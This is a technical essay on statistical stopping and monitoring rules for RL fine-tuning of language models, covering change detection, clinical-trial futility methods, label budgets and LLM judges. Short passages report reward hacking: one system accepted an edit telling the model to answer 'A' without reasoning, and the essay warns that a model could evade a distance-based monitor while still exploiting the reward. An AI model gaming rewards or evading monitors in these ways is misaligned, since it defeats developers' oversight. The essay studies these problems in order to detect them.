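Ville's inequality assumes that nobody adds money to the account, so it no longer applies once the developers top it up, and given enough labels a false alarm becomes certain. The usual guarantee in change detection concerns the average run length, the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. With Shiryaev–Roberts, the developers have added n units after n labels. Since the bets are fair at best, average wealth is at most n, so the average number of labels before a false alarm is at least the threshold. CUSUM's wealth never exceeds that of Shiryaev–Roberts, so the same guarantee covers it. For the Cavaliers, the threshold was 1,000, which allowed an average of one false alarm per thousand games, or one in more than ten seasons.

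A guarantee on the average time to a false alarm is weaker than a cap on the probability of one. As Ramdas (2026) points out in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, the average is a poor guide to when false alarms occur. A rule that raises an alarm at the first label half the time, and otherwise waits for 10,000 labels, has an average of about 5,000 labels but would halt half of all runs immediately. A CUSUM account with a 10% stake and a threshold of 40 has a less extreme version of the problem. Its first false alarm in a flat run comes after about 7,800 labels on average, but it would still falsely halt roughly one in five flat runs of 2,000 labels (own calculation).

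Ramdas also proves that for CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and the wider family they belong to, the probability of a false alarm within the first t labels is at most t divided by the threshold. This excludes rules like the one that raises an alarm at the first label half the time. Because the result can count labels instead of training steps, long periods without new labels don't add to the false-alarm bound, which suits a plan whose looks depend on events. But the bound is loose. Guaranteeing at most 2.5% false halts over 2,000 labels would require a threshold of 80,000, and the account would need about 1,000 labels at step 8,000 to reach it (own calculation). Developers who want to use CUSUM would do better to simulate flat runs and choose the lowest threshold that keeps false halts acceptable.

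Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, explain that a detector with a limited average run length can typically react equally fast whenever the change comes, but one with a capped false-alarm probability can't, because part of its error allowance must be kept for an unlimited future.

An RL run ends, however, and developers examine only a limited number of checkpoints, so they can cap the probability without waiting too long. The simplest way is to open a new account at each checkpoint they examine and give it a share of the total error. If a total of 2.5% is split equally over five looks, each account has a threshold of 200. If the number of looks is not fixed in advance, developers can use the division that Usama and Qadir apply to an endless series of updates, in which the k-th test receives 6/(π²k²) of the total. The threshold at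 look k is then about 66k². The account opened at the fourth look must therefore reach a wealth of about 1,050, which takes 640 labels on average at a true win rate of 42%, compared with 480 for a threshold of 200 (own calculation).

### Locating the turning point

An alarm at step 8,000 shows that performance has fallen, but not when the fall began. Changepoint methods can use the data collected so far to find a range of plausible starting steps. The procedure by Saha and Ramdas works with any detector. For each possible starting step, it tests whether the earlier data look like the old state and the later data like the new one, and it keeps the steps it can't reject. If the data are independent and their initial distribution is known, the resulting set contains the true starting step with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

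That probability applies only if the alarm was genuine. If the detector raised the alarm before any change, the true date is still in the future, so no set of past dates can contain it. Saha and Ramdas prove that no method can avoid this restriction when the detector is certain to give a false alarm eventually. An estimated turning point therefore adds no evidence, beyond the alarm itself, that the run has declined.

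Their method also assumes a sudden switch, as in their test, where a stream of mostly positive reviews turns mostly negative. In the worked example the change is gradual, and the peak is almost impossible to locate. The checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 5,000 would each win more than 49% of comparisons with the one at step 4,000. Evaluators would have to give about 50,000 verdicts for an 80% chance of showing that step 5,000 is worse than step 4,000 (own calculation).

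The exact peak matters little because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly as good. It is more useful to know when the loss passed the margin, which in the example happens near step 7,050. Fresh comparisons of saved checkpoints are better evidence of that point than the labels that set off the alarm, which probably overstate the decline. Evaluators can compare steps 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 with step 4,000, and the developers can look for the latest checkpoint without a substantial loss. With 400 verdicts per comparison, each win rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the comparisons will narrow the point to a range of a few thousand steps.

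### Stopping after two consecutive declines

Many teams will prefer a rule that needs no statistics. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose one in *EvalStop* for shared computing clusters. When a job's evaluation score falls twice in a row, the system ends the job, frees its processors and keeps the best checkpoint. The researchers considered CUSUM but chose the simpler rule because an operator can easily understand how many bad scores it takes to stop a run.

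The rule was tested in a simulator with 200 jobs at a time, most of them RL runs. Sixty per cent of the RL runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. The other 40% were healthy. Scores arrived after every 15% of a run, six times before the end. Of the runs the rule stopped, 98.3% were declining (precision), and it stopped 99.3% of all declining runs (recall). It also stopped 1.5% of the healthy runs. A rule based on the training loss levelling off stopped only 38% of the declining runs and about a quarter of the healthy ones. Ending every run at a fixed point stopped all the declining runs but also 64.5% of the healthy ones.

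These results depend on how healthy runs are simulated. Apart from noise, those runs keep improving to the end, so two declines in a row are rare. With noisier scores, precision fell to 81% and recall to 70%, while false stops rose to 14%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of curve are idealised and that the main gap in their evidence is the lack of a test on real training records.

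The rule performs much worse on a run that has levelled off. If six scores differ only by independent noise, all 720 orderings are equally likely, and 349 of them contain no two consecutive declines. The rule would therefore stop the run with probability 1 − 349/720, or about 52%. With the five looks of the worked example, the probability is 42% (own calculation). The planned boundary of z = 2.57 halts only 2.5% of flat runs.

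More labels would not reduce false stops. They shrink the random differences between scores, but the rule ignores the size of a decline, so a fall of 0.1 points counts as much as a fall of 10. Requiring three consecutive declines lowers the chance of a false stop over six scores to 11% (own calculation), but delays the response. In the simulator, requiring three declines cut the number of stopped jobs from 93 to 57, and requiring four cut it to 2, because most runs ended before the scores could fall that many times. In the worked example, the third decline after the peak at step 4,000 would not come until step 10,000, when the run is over.

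Stopping a flat run does less harm than stopping an improving one, and the best checkpoint is kept, so the rule may be acceptable where the only goal is to save computing time. But triggering the rule is not evidence that a model has got worse. In a monitoring plan, two consecutive declines are a good reason to collect fresh labels comparing the current checkpoint with the best earlier one, and to use that comparison to decide whether to stop.

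### Automatic signals that prompt a human look

Signals that need no human labels can serve the same purpose every few training steps. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) develops one from a reward model's internal representations. A reward model converts an answer into a list of numbers, from which it calculates the score. Miao, Ding and colleagues trained a reward model that compresses this list to keep what predicts human preferences and discard the rest.

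They first run answers from the model before RL through this reward model, and record the average of the resulting lists of numbers and how the numbers vary together. They then run answers from the model in training through it and measure how far each answer's list is from that average. They use Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the original answers varied little. An answer counts as an outlier if the original model would produce one at least that far from the average less than 1% of the time, and the signal is the share of outliers. Across four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this share stayed low early in training and rose sharply when the answers began to exploit the reward.

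Miao and colleagues also used the signal to decide when to stop training one of these models, Llama2-7B, on rewards from an ordinary reward model. On two sets of prompts, the model stopped this way won more comparisons than either the model trained to the end or one trained with a KL penalty. This is encouraging because a developer could keep the existing reward and run the special model only as a monitor.

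The evidence is still well short of what would justify a halt. GPT-4 judged both the win rates and which answers were exploiting the reward. It identified exploitation by looking for repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question, so the experiments provide little evidence about fluent but wrong answers. The signal was unreliable when computed from an ordinary reward model's internal representations, where outliers often had nothing to do with exploitation. Because it measures distance from the original model's answers, it could also rise when the model learns something new and useful. The paper also proposes penalising this distance during training. Developers who do that should not rely on it as a monitor, because the model may learn to keep the distance small while exploiting the reward in another way.

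Simpler measures of change also don't show whether a model has become better or worse. Across 256 trained variants, Usama and Qadir found that KL distance from the old model closely tracked the share of decisions that changed outside the intended area, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But for their medical and legal updates, 7% to 13% of answers outside that area switched between right and wrong, while overall accuracy there moved by at most 1.3 points. On open-ended chat, even the unchanged model gave substantially different answers to 11% to 21% of prompts when it processed them in different batches, so a small rise in such a measure may not reflect any change in the model.

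A plan can use these signals to trigger an unplanned look, but allow a halt only on the basis of a human comparison. It might name three signals, such as the share of outliers, average answer length and the gap between the training grader and a stronger LLM judge, and set a threshold for each from the early part of the run or from earlier healthy runs. If any signal passes its threshold, the developers collect a fresh batch of human labels on the current checkpoint and count the look against the error reserved for unplanned looks. A false trigger then wastes a few hundred labels rather than ending a good run, so the thresholds can be fairly sensitive.

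The planned looks should go ahead even if no signal raises an alarm. Each signal is chosen to detect a known kind of failure, and training may produce a different one. For example, an alarm for repetition or rambling would probably not have gone off in the QuALITY experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the arguments became more convincing.

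## Stopping because further training is unlikely to help

A run can be worth stopping even if the model has not got worse. Once performance has levelled off, more training uses computing time and labels and gives the model more opportunity to exploit the reward. Developers use a harm boundary to judge whether performance has already fallen, and a futility rule to judge whether it is still likely to rise enough to matter.

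*Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two situations that trialists call "futility". The first is that the treatment may not work, as in an HIV vaccine trial with more than 5,000 participants that found an efficacy of only 6%. The second is that the trial may be unable to give an answer. In a COVID-19 trial of drugs against blood clots, only 5 of 558 patients had any of the outcome events, too few for a reliable comparison. The second situation can also arise in RL, where 400 verdicts will usually fail to show that a checkpoint with a true win rate of 53% is better. More labels would help in that case, but more training might not.

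### Conditional power

Conditional power is the probability that the final result will be statistically significant, given the data so far and an assumed effect in the data still to come. Let t be the share of the planned data already collected, Z the current z-score, and θ the average final z-score if the assumed effect held throughout. If the final result must reach 1.96, then

conditional power = Φ( (√t·Z + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t) )

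where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The existing data contribute √t·Z to the final z-score. The remaining data should add θ(1 − t) on average, give or take a chance error of typical size √(1 − t).

Ortega‐Villa and colleagues give the example of a trial with 85% power (θ = 3) and a z-score of only 0.3 at the halfway point. The existing data contribute 0.21. Under the planned effect, the second half should add 1.5, for a total of 1.71. Subtracting 1.96 gives −0.25, and dividing by √0.5 gives −0.35, so conditional power is 36%. If the current trend continues instead, the second half should add another 0.21, and conditional power is 1%.

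To put the same case in terms of verdicts, suppose developers plan 1,600 comparisons of two saved checkpoints, and the newer one has won 404 of the first 800. It needs 840 wins in all, so it must win 436 of the remaining 800, or 54.5%. That could easily happen if its true win rate is about 54%, as the developers had hoped, but would hardly ever happen if its true rate is the 50.5% seen so far (own calculation).

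Trialists often consider stopping if conditional power drops below 20%. The risk of missing a real effect then depends heavily on the effect they assume for the remaining data. If this risk is 10% without monitoring, it rises to at most 12.5% when investigators calculate conditional power under the planned effect, however often they look. It rises to 30.6% if they use the current trend and look six times, because early estimates vary widely and the calculation assumes that every downward swing will last.

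LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the lung cancer drug nintedanib, stopped enrolling patients in 2011 because it seemed unlikely to show a benefit. With almost half the planned events recorded, conditional power was 10% under the current trend, but it would have been 62% under the planned effect. When the investigators analysed the fuller data a year later, they found that the drug had significantly delayed disease progression (p = 0.04). The use of the current trend may not fully explain the difference between the interim and final results, because the interim analysis relied on the treating investigators' judgements of progression and the final one on a central review.

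### Predictive power and beta spending

After a disappointing start, the planned effect looks too optimistic and the current trend is too erratic to rely on. Predictive power is a compromise that averages conditional power over many possible effects, giving more weight to those that fit the data and any earlier evidence. In the case with a halfway z-score of 0.3, predictive power is 6% if the investigators have no earlier evidence (own calculation). RL developers often have such evidence in their records of similar runs.

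Beta spending limits the risk that a futility rule will stop a trial when the effect is real. Beta is the probability of missing a real effect, so a trial with 85% power has a beta of 15%. Investigators divide this 15% among the looks, much as error spending divides the allowed probability of a false alarm. The table gives the z-scores below which a trial with four looks would stop, under a cautious and an aggressive way of spending the 15%.

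| Data collected | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.06 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 0.98 | 1.57 |
| 100% | 2.01 | 2.01 |

By the halfway point, the cautious plan has used 1.8 percentage points of its 15-point allowance and the aggressive plan has used 11 (own calculation). The aggressive plan can stop a trial even when early results favour the treatment, and it needs about a third more patients to keep the same power. An RL plan can use the same idea by capping the total chance of abandoning a run that is still improving, and using little of that allowance at the first looks.

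A futility rule can be binding or non-binding. Under a binding rule, investigators must stop once the result crosses the futility boundary. Some of the trials they stop would otherwise have ended in a false claim of benefit, so they can use a slightly easier threshold for success at the end. But if they continue after crossing the boundary, false claims become more common than planned. A non-binding rule does not change the final threshold, so investigators can continue for a good reason without raising the risk of a false claim. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues advise against the easier threshold because even well-planned guidelines get overruled.

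A non-binding rule suits RL better too, because one number will rarely capture every reason to continue. The plan should still state the rule and the assumed effect in advance. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that two-thirds of the studies reported futility without giving statistical details.

### The aducanumab trials

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 the drug company Biogen began two identical trials, ENGAGE and EMERGE, which together enrolled 3,285 patients. Patients received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo for 18 months, and the main measure was how far they declined on a scale of dementia symptoms.

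*Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) describes the futility rule for two aducanumab trials. When about half the patients had finished, statisticians would calculate each trial's conditional power, with a threshold of 20%, assuming that the remaining data would show the average effect across both trials.

By December 2018, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE, but 15% more in ENGAGE. The two results nearly cancelled out, so the calculation gave a conditional power of 12% for EMERGE and 0% for ENGAGE. The monitoring committee recommended stopping both trials. Biogen (2019) announced the decision on 21 March and stated that safety concerns had played no part in it.

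More results had come in since December. When Biogen analysed everything collected up to the announcement, the high dose had slowed decline by 22% in EMERGE (p = 0.012), while high-dose patients in ENGAGE had declined 2% more than those on placebo. The FDA also asked for conditional power to be recalculated from the December data, using each trial's own trend. It was still 0% for ENGAGE but 59% for EMERGE, so Biogen had stopped EMERGE for futility when it was more likely than not to succeed if its trend continued.

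The calculation had assumed that the drug would have a similar effect in both trials. Gallo and Roychoudhury worked out how often a 20% rule would wrongly flag a trial of an effective drug at the halfway point. The rate is 9.2% if the rule uses only that trial's own trend, and 4.6% if it averages two trials with the same true effect, so Biogen's plan was reasonable in theory. But if the drug works in only one of the two trials, averaging raises the rate for that trial to 17%.

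The calculation also assumed that the effect would stay constant over time, but in 2017 Biogen had raised the high dose from 6 to 10 mg/kg for the roughly 70% of patients who carried a gene variant that makes side effects more likely. Later patients could therefore receive more of the drug than earlier ones, and the change affected more people in EMERGE. Emerson (2022), in *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong*, argues that Biogen should have discarded the futility analysis after this change. Emerson would in any case have required conditional power below 1.5% in both trials and examined the data that arrived between December and March before acting.

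The FDA told Biogen in June 2019 that it would have been better not to declare futility. The dispute over whether EMERGE had shown that the drug worked was separate and much more bitter. Schneider (2022), in *Aducanumab Trials Emerge But Don't Engage*, argues that any analysis after a futility stop is post hoc, and that two identical trials with opposite results fail to confirm each other. Schneider also points to the placebo groups, which declined by 1.74 points in EMERGE and 1.56 in ENGAGE. That difference is nearly half as large as the drug's apparent benefit of 0.39 points. Emerson disagrees that stopping for futility changes how to read a p-value, but objects to treating the better of two trials as if it had been the only one.

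In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee considered whether the EMERGE trial alone was strong evidence that aducanumab worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain (BioSpace, 2020). The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 because it reduced amyloid, although its own statisticians dissented (Endpoints News, *'Biased and misleading'*). The FDA required another trial to confirm a clinical benefit, but Biogen later decided to close that trial and give up the licence (Pink Sheet, *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?*).

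The sceptics may well be right about the drug, but the futility decision was poor either way. It was based on an average effect that matched neither trial, and finishing the trials would have given a much clearer answer.

### Why the calculation suits labelling better than training

Conditional power works well for deciding whether to keep labelling a comparison between two saved checkpoints, because neither model changes and so the effect is constant, as the method assumes. It works badly for deciding whether to keep training, because training curves flatten, jump or turn. In the worked example, the model adds 15% of its peak gain between steps 2,000 and 4,000. At that pace it would reach 146% of the peak gain by step 10,000, but on the logarithmic curve it ends with 21% (own calculation).

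Developers may change an RL run partway through, much as Biogen changed its dose. After a change to the learning rate, the KL penalty, the mix of prompts or the reward model, earlier looks are little help in predicting later results, so the plan should suspend the futility rule until at least one new look. Averaging can also mislead, because an overall win rate can hide continuing gains in one group of tasks just as it can hide losses. Developers should check each broad group before they call a run futile.

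### Testing whether the gains are still large enough

Developers can test whether recent gains are still worth having instead of forecasting the end of a run. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) does this for systems that improve a language model by repeatedly editing its prompt or a document of instructions. In each round, the system proposes an edit, tries it on a fixed set of validation questions, and keeps it only if the score rises.

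Their method bets against the claim that the next edit can be expected to raise accuracy by at least 1 percentage point. Each question multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + λ(0.01 − X)

where λ is the stake, and X is 1 if the edit corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a right one and 0 if nothing changes. With a stake of 0.4, the three multipliers are 0.604, 1.404 and 1.004. If the edits change nothing at all, 200 questions multiply the wealth by 2.2 per round, and it passes the alarm threshold of 20 in the fourth round (own calculation). The method also opens a new account every round, as in the restarted tests for detecting a decline. When one of them sets off the alarm, the system returns the version it had just before the richest account was opened.

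On SearchQA, a set of trivia questions, the method stopped at round 4 of a planned 40 and saved 91.6% of the tokens. The version it returned scored 82.43% on unseen questions, compared with 82.00% for the full run. On a spreadsheet benchmark, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11, and the method correctly raised no alarm.

On the mathematics benchmark LiveMath, the method stopped at round 8. Without the method, the system accepted an edit at round 16 instructing the model to answer "A" without reasoning. This raised the score because "A" was correct unusually often. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not detect reward hacking, and that it stopped because real improvement had already ended. If the system had found the same trick in round 3, the test would have counted it as a large gain and a reason to continue.

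Stopping early probably lowered scores slightly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the early versions scored 0.8, 1.6 and 1.2 points below the full runs for the three models tested. No single difference was statistically significant, but together they suggest a real loss of about 1 point (own calculation). This loss is unsurprising because gains too small to count in one round can still add up. At 0.3 points a round, the 36 rounds that the method skipped on SearchQA would have added almost 11 points. The system also discards bad edits, so it can keep improving even when the average edit does nothing.

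The guarantee is also weak. If worthwhile gains continue, it ensures only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 rounds, half the length of a 40-round run.

It is also unclear how well the method would carry over to RL, because Yin and colleagues tested it on edits to text, not on training that changes a model's weights. An RL run has no step that rejects bad updates, so harmful changes stay in the model. Human preferences are also much noisier than right-or-wrong grades. Distinguishing a 51% win rate from 50% with 80% power takes about 20,000 verdicts (own calculation), so an RL plan has to test for larger gains over longer stretches of training.

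### A rule for deciding whether to continue

A simple trigger fires when the newest checkpoint wins fewer than half of its fresh comparisons with the best earlier one. In the worked example, with 400 verdicts, it would fire 81% of the time at step 6,000, where a harm boundary of 1.96 detects the decline only 15% of the time. It would also fire 9% of the time at step 4,000, when the model is still improving, and about half the time at any look in a flat run (own calculation). The trigger is far too sensitive to stop a run automatically, but it is a good reason to work out whether the next stretch of training is worth running.

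Continuing is worthwhile if

p × G × v > C + L + q × m × D.

On the left, p is the probability of a worthwhile gain, G is its size in points of win rate, and v is the value of one point. On the right, C is the cost of computing and L is the cost of labels. The last term covers the risk of a later decline. Its probability is q, m is the probability that it goes unnoticed and the developers release the worse model, and D is the damage from that release. If the developers notice the decline, they lose little beyond the cost of computing and labels, because they still have the best checkpoint.

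Suppose the compute for the next 2,000 steps costs 1 unit and the labels cost 0.2. The developers estimate a 30% chance of gaining 3 points, each worth 2 units, so the expected gain is 1.8 units. They also estimate a 40% chance of a decline and a 10% chance of missing a decline if one occurs. A missed decline would do 8 units of damage, which adds 0.32 units. The total expected cost is 1.52 units, less than the expected gain, so they should continue. If the chance of a gain were below about 25% and the other figures were the same, they should stop (own calculation).

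Looking only one stretch ahead would undervalue runs that improve late, as the spreadsheet run did. Developers should repeat the calculation for two or three stretches and continue if any of them is worth its total cost. As with the harm boundary, they can be less cautious about stopping than a drug company because a stopped run can resume.

The hardest number to estimate is p. The slope between the last two looks is a poor guide, so developers should base the estimate on how often earlier runs of the same kind gained as much after reaching a similar point. Few teams will have many such runs. If 2 out of 10 runs gained as much, the estimate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56% (own calculation), which includes the 25% threshold for the decision. When the estimate is that uncertain, a cheap stretch of further training is usually the better choice, provided that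 the harm boundary stays in force.

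## How often to look and how many human labels to buy

The worked example has so far used 400 human verdicts at each of five looks, which is enough to catch a large decline but far too few to catch a slight one. Developers can calculate how many verdicts they need from the halting threshold, the size of the decline they want to catch, and the acceptable chance of missing it.

### Labels for a single look

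If two checkpoints are about equally good, n verdicts give a win rate with a standard error of 0.5/√n. A one-sided test at the 2.5% level raises the alarm when the observed win rate is at least 1.96 standard errors below 50%. To catch a decline 80% of the time, the true win rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors below that threshold, because 80% of results land less than 0.84 standard errors above the true rate. The drop below 50%, written δ, must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors:

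δ = 2.80 × 0.5/√n, so n = 2.80²/(4δ²) ≈ 1.96/δ².

(1.96 appears again by coincidence.) *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the same formula for comparing any two language models. Detecting a 5-point drop, to the 45% margin, takes about 785 verdicts. Detecting the 2.3-point drop at step 6,000 takes about 3,700, because halving the drop quadruples the number needed.

The table shows how many verdicts are needed at one look for an 80% chance of an alarm, under each of the three harm-boundary thresholds considered earlier (own calculation).

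| True win rate | z = 1.28 | z = 1.96 | z = 2.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.7% (step 6,000) | 2,100 | 3,700 | 5,600 |
| 45% (the margin) | 450 | 785 | 1,170 |
| 42% (step 8,000) | 170 | 300 | 440 |
| 34% (step 10,000) | 45 | 75 | 110 |

400 verdicts are about right for detecting the loss at step 8,000, but developers who want to stop close to the margin need two or three times as many. The labels needed to detect the loss at step 6,000, in the first row, are not worth paying for because the developers have agreed to tolerate that loss.

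Lee advises collecting 30 to 100 verdicts as a pilot and putting the observed gap from a 50% win rate into the formula. In Lee's example, a win rate of 56% over 50 verdicts means a full study needs 731 verdicts for 90% power. But the margin of error with 50 verdicts is about 14 points, so the true gap could be zero, or it could be 20 points, which would take only 66 verdicts to detect (own calculation). For monitoring, it is better to take δ from the plan's own margin, which doesn't depend on a noisy early result.

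Small gaps are common even between unrelated models. Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. Each pair had at least 200 verdicts. In six pairs the win rate was within 10 points of 50%, and the typical gap among those six would take about 500 verdicts to detect with 90% power. The gap between two checkpoints from one run will usually be smaller than that.

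Lee also argues that curated prompts make differences easier to see because preferences vary less from prompt to prompt, but the evidence for this is thin. On MT-Bench, a small curated set, the median gap was 28.5 points, compared with 32.1 on Chatbot Arena, and the closest pairs were also closer on MT-Bench. Even if curated prompts did exaggerate differences, they would change the meaning of a margin that the developers set for ordinary use.

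### Ties, disagreement and repeated verdicts

Lee discards ties, so the formula counts only verdicts that pick a winner. If 30% of verdicts are ties, collecting 785 decisive ones takes about 1,120 in all. Allowing ties can still reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose evaluators see no difference on 30% of prompts and flip a coin when forced to choose. The coin flips add only noise. If evaluators can call a tie instead, and each tie counts as half a win, the overall win rate is still 45%, but about 550 verdicts give the same standard error as 785 forced choices (own calculation). The saving disappears if evaluators call ties to avoid thinking about hard cases.

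In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, pairs of human raters gave the same answer exactly the same score only 46% to 53% of the time. The formula already allows for real differences in taste, because it treats each verdict as little better than a coin toss, but it doesn't allow for carelessness. If a fifth of the verdicts are random, a 5-point drop shows up as 4 points, and the number of labels needed rises from 785 to about 1,230 (own calculation).

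A small team of evaluators causes a different problem, because their personal leanings don't average out completely. Suppose ten people judge the same two checkpoints, and their individual win rates for one of them vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their leanings then leave a typical error of 1.6 points in the average win rate, however many verdicts each person gives. Matching the precision of 785 independent verdicts would take about 3,600 verdicts from these ten people but only about 980 from a team of forty (own calculation). This is consistent with Lee's figures, in which a correlation of just 0.001 among all the verdicts makes it practically impossible to detect a 5-point gap with 90% power. Lee found almost no correlation within prompts on Chatbot Arena, but that check would not reveal the leanings of a small hired team.

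*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also found that accounting for each rater's habits raises the number of raters needed per item. On one measure, the best number rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another. If a plan requires only an overall win rate, giving different prompts to different people provides the same variety of raters more cheaply.

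Asking several people about the same pair of answers is usually poor value. With m verdicts per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the total number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With three verdicts per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number of verdicts needed rises from 785 to about 1,260 (own calculation). A small batch with two verdicts per prompt is still useful for measuring how well evaluators agree.

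Long prompts are an exception, because reading them takes most of the time. Developers can generate several answers to each prompt from both checkpoints and have one evaluator judge several pairs in a row. The best number of pairs is roughly

√( (reading time/judging time) × (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

A QuALITY passage takes about 15 minutes to read in full. If each pair then takes 3 minutes to judge and the correlation between pairs from the same passage is 0.2, the best number of pairs per passage is between four and five. Judging four pairs per passage instead of one reduces the total time by about 40%. For a prompt that takes one minute to read, the best number is one (own calculation).

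### What 2,000 labels cost

Published pay rates are scarce. In their QuALITY study, Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct judgement and $1.50 for each wrong one, with a three-minute limit. For judgements of programs, with a ten-minute limit, they paid from $1 for a confident wrong verdict to $9 for a confident right one. At these rates, 2,000 labels would cost $3,000 to $6,000 for reading tasks and $2,000 to $18,000 for programs. At the study's error rates, the reading labels would cost $4,200 to $4,800 (own calculation). These evaluators judged single answers, and comparing two long answers may take longer.

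Bonuses like these require known answers, so they don't work for preferences. Developers would have to pay by the hour or by the verdict instead, and use anchor items to check for carelessness. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of language models, allows for 25 judgements an hour, which it calls conservative. At that rate, 2,000 labels would take 80 hours. At Wen and colleagues' time limits, the same number would take 100 hours for reading tasks and 333 for programs (own calculation).

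Labels must also arrive quickly. If the 10,000 steps take five days, a run covers 2,000 steps a day. Verdicts on step 8,000 that take a day will arrive just as the run ends, too late for halting to save any training. Twenty evaluators working at the same time could finish 400 three-minute verdicts in an hour. A developer who can't arrange that should either pause training at each look or use the looks mainly to choose which checkpoint to keep.

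Catching the decline at step 8,000 saves a fifth of the run's compute. If half of all runs decline as in the example and the harm boundary of 2.57 catches 76% of those declines by then, the average saving is 7.6% of a run's cost. About $4,500 of labels would pay for themselves in compute only if the run cost more than about $60,000. With expert labels at $9 each, that threshold rises to about $240,000 (own calculation). For small runs, then, the reason to buy human labels is to avoid releasing a damaged model. For a run that costs millions of dollars, 400 labels per look is probably too few, because even 10,000 labels would be a minor expense.

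### How to space the looks

Frequent evaluation can save compute when each evaluation uses little of it. In Zhang and colleagues' EvalStop simulator, a rule that stops a run after two consecutive declines saved 24.1% of planned compute with an evaluation every 5% of training, 9.9% with one every 15%, and 0.7% with one every 30%.

These figures are of little help in deciding how often to buy human labels. Each evaluation in the simulator took one to five minutes of processor time and had no human labeling cost. The longest RL jobs used eight processors for six hours. Even at an assumed $5 per processor-hour, such a job costs $240, about the price of 100 human labels (own calculation).

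The steep fall in savings also comes partly from EvalStop's rule, which requires two consecutive declines. With scores at 30%, 60% and 90% of a run, and a peak between 55% and 75%, these can rarely occur before the end. One bad look is enough to cross a harm boundary, so wide spacing affects it less. Frequent scoring also has a drawback under EvalStop's rule, which would stop about 96% of runs that had levelled off if there were 19 noisy scores before the end (own calculation).

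When the total number of labels is fixed, more looks mean fewer labels at each. The table compares five plans for the worked example (own calculation). Each plan keeps false halts to 2.5% over the run and makes every comparison with the checkpoint at step 4,000.

| Plan | Average labels in a flat run | Caught by step 7,000 | By step 8,000 | By step 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 looks of 400 | 2,000 | 5% | 76% | 76% |
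| 10 looks of 200 | 2,000 | 9% | 37% | 82% |
| 20 looks of 100 | 2,000 | 4% | 15% | 46% |
| 5 looks of 400, then 400 more if suspicious | 2,200 | 8% | 93% | 93% |
| 10 looks of 100, then 400 more if suspicious | 1,740 | 24% | 74% | 98% |

Twenty small looks do worst. Each look has too few labels to detect anything less than a collapse, and each needs a stricter threshold because there are so many looks. The five-look plans do well partly by luck, because one of their looks falls exactly at step 8,000. If the decline had begun a thousand steps later, they would not have produced clear evidence until the end of the run.

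The last plan is the best value. At each look, the developers collect a second batch of 400 fresh comparisons if the checkpoint wins 45 or fewer of the first 100, and they halt the run if the second batch has a z-score of −2.21 or below. Most of the labels go to checkpoints that already look doubtful. But the plan needs evaluators who can deliver 400 verdicts at short notice.

Looks can also come at equal intervals of the square root of KL distance from the starting model, rather than at fixed numbers of steps. Quality depended on this square root in the gold-model experiment. The choice matters mainly under a strong KL penalty, when a team that looks at fixed step intervals may keep buying labels for a model that has barely changed. But the model can change while its KL distance stays the same, so a plan based on KL distance should also set a maximum number of steps between looks.

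Looks at fixed times of day suit evaluators but track training progress poorly. If answers grow longer, each step takes more time and a day covers less training. A sensible compromise is to schedule looks by step or distance, book evaluators for the times when those looks are expected, and add a look when an automatic signal, such as a jump in answer length, appears.

### Using an LLM judge to stretch human labels

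An LLM judge can compare thousands of answers cheaply. Prediction-powered inference estimates the win rate from the judge's verdicts on all the prompts, then corrects that estimate using human verdicts on a random sample. Suppose the judge compares two checkpoints on 8,000 prompts and picks the newer one 48% of the time. On a random sample of 600 of those prompts, people pick the newer one 43% of the time and the judge picks it 47% of the time. The judge's rate is 4 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 48 − 4 = 44%.

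The correction works on average even if the judge is badly biased, because the random sample reveals the bias. A good judge makes the estimate more precise. What matters is R², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives how many human labels a study then needs. If it would take n* human labels without a judge, and the judge assesses N items, the number is

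N(1 − R²)/(N/n* − R²).

The number of human labels needed never falls below n*(1 − R²), however many items the judge assesses. In Kim's example, a study that would need 200 human labels without the judge needs only 65 when R² is 0.7 and the judge assesses 2,000 items.

An R² of 0.7 is optimistic for preferences. If a judge agrees with people on 75% of comparisons between evenly matched checkpoints, its verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 with theirs, so R² is only 0.25. With 8,000 judged prompts, that reduces the 785 labels to about 600 (own calculation). *M-GATE*, in which raters scored single outputs, reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.70 between judges and people, which would reduce the 785 to between 400 and 510 at best (own calculation).

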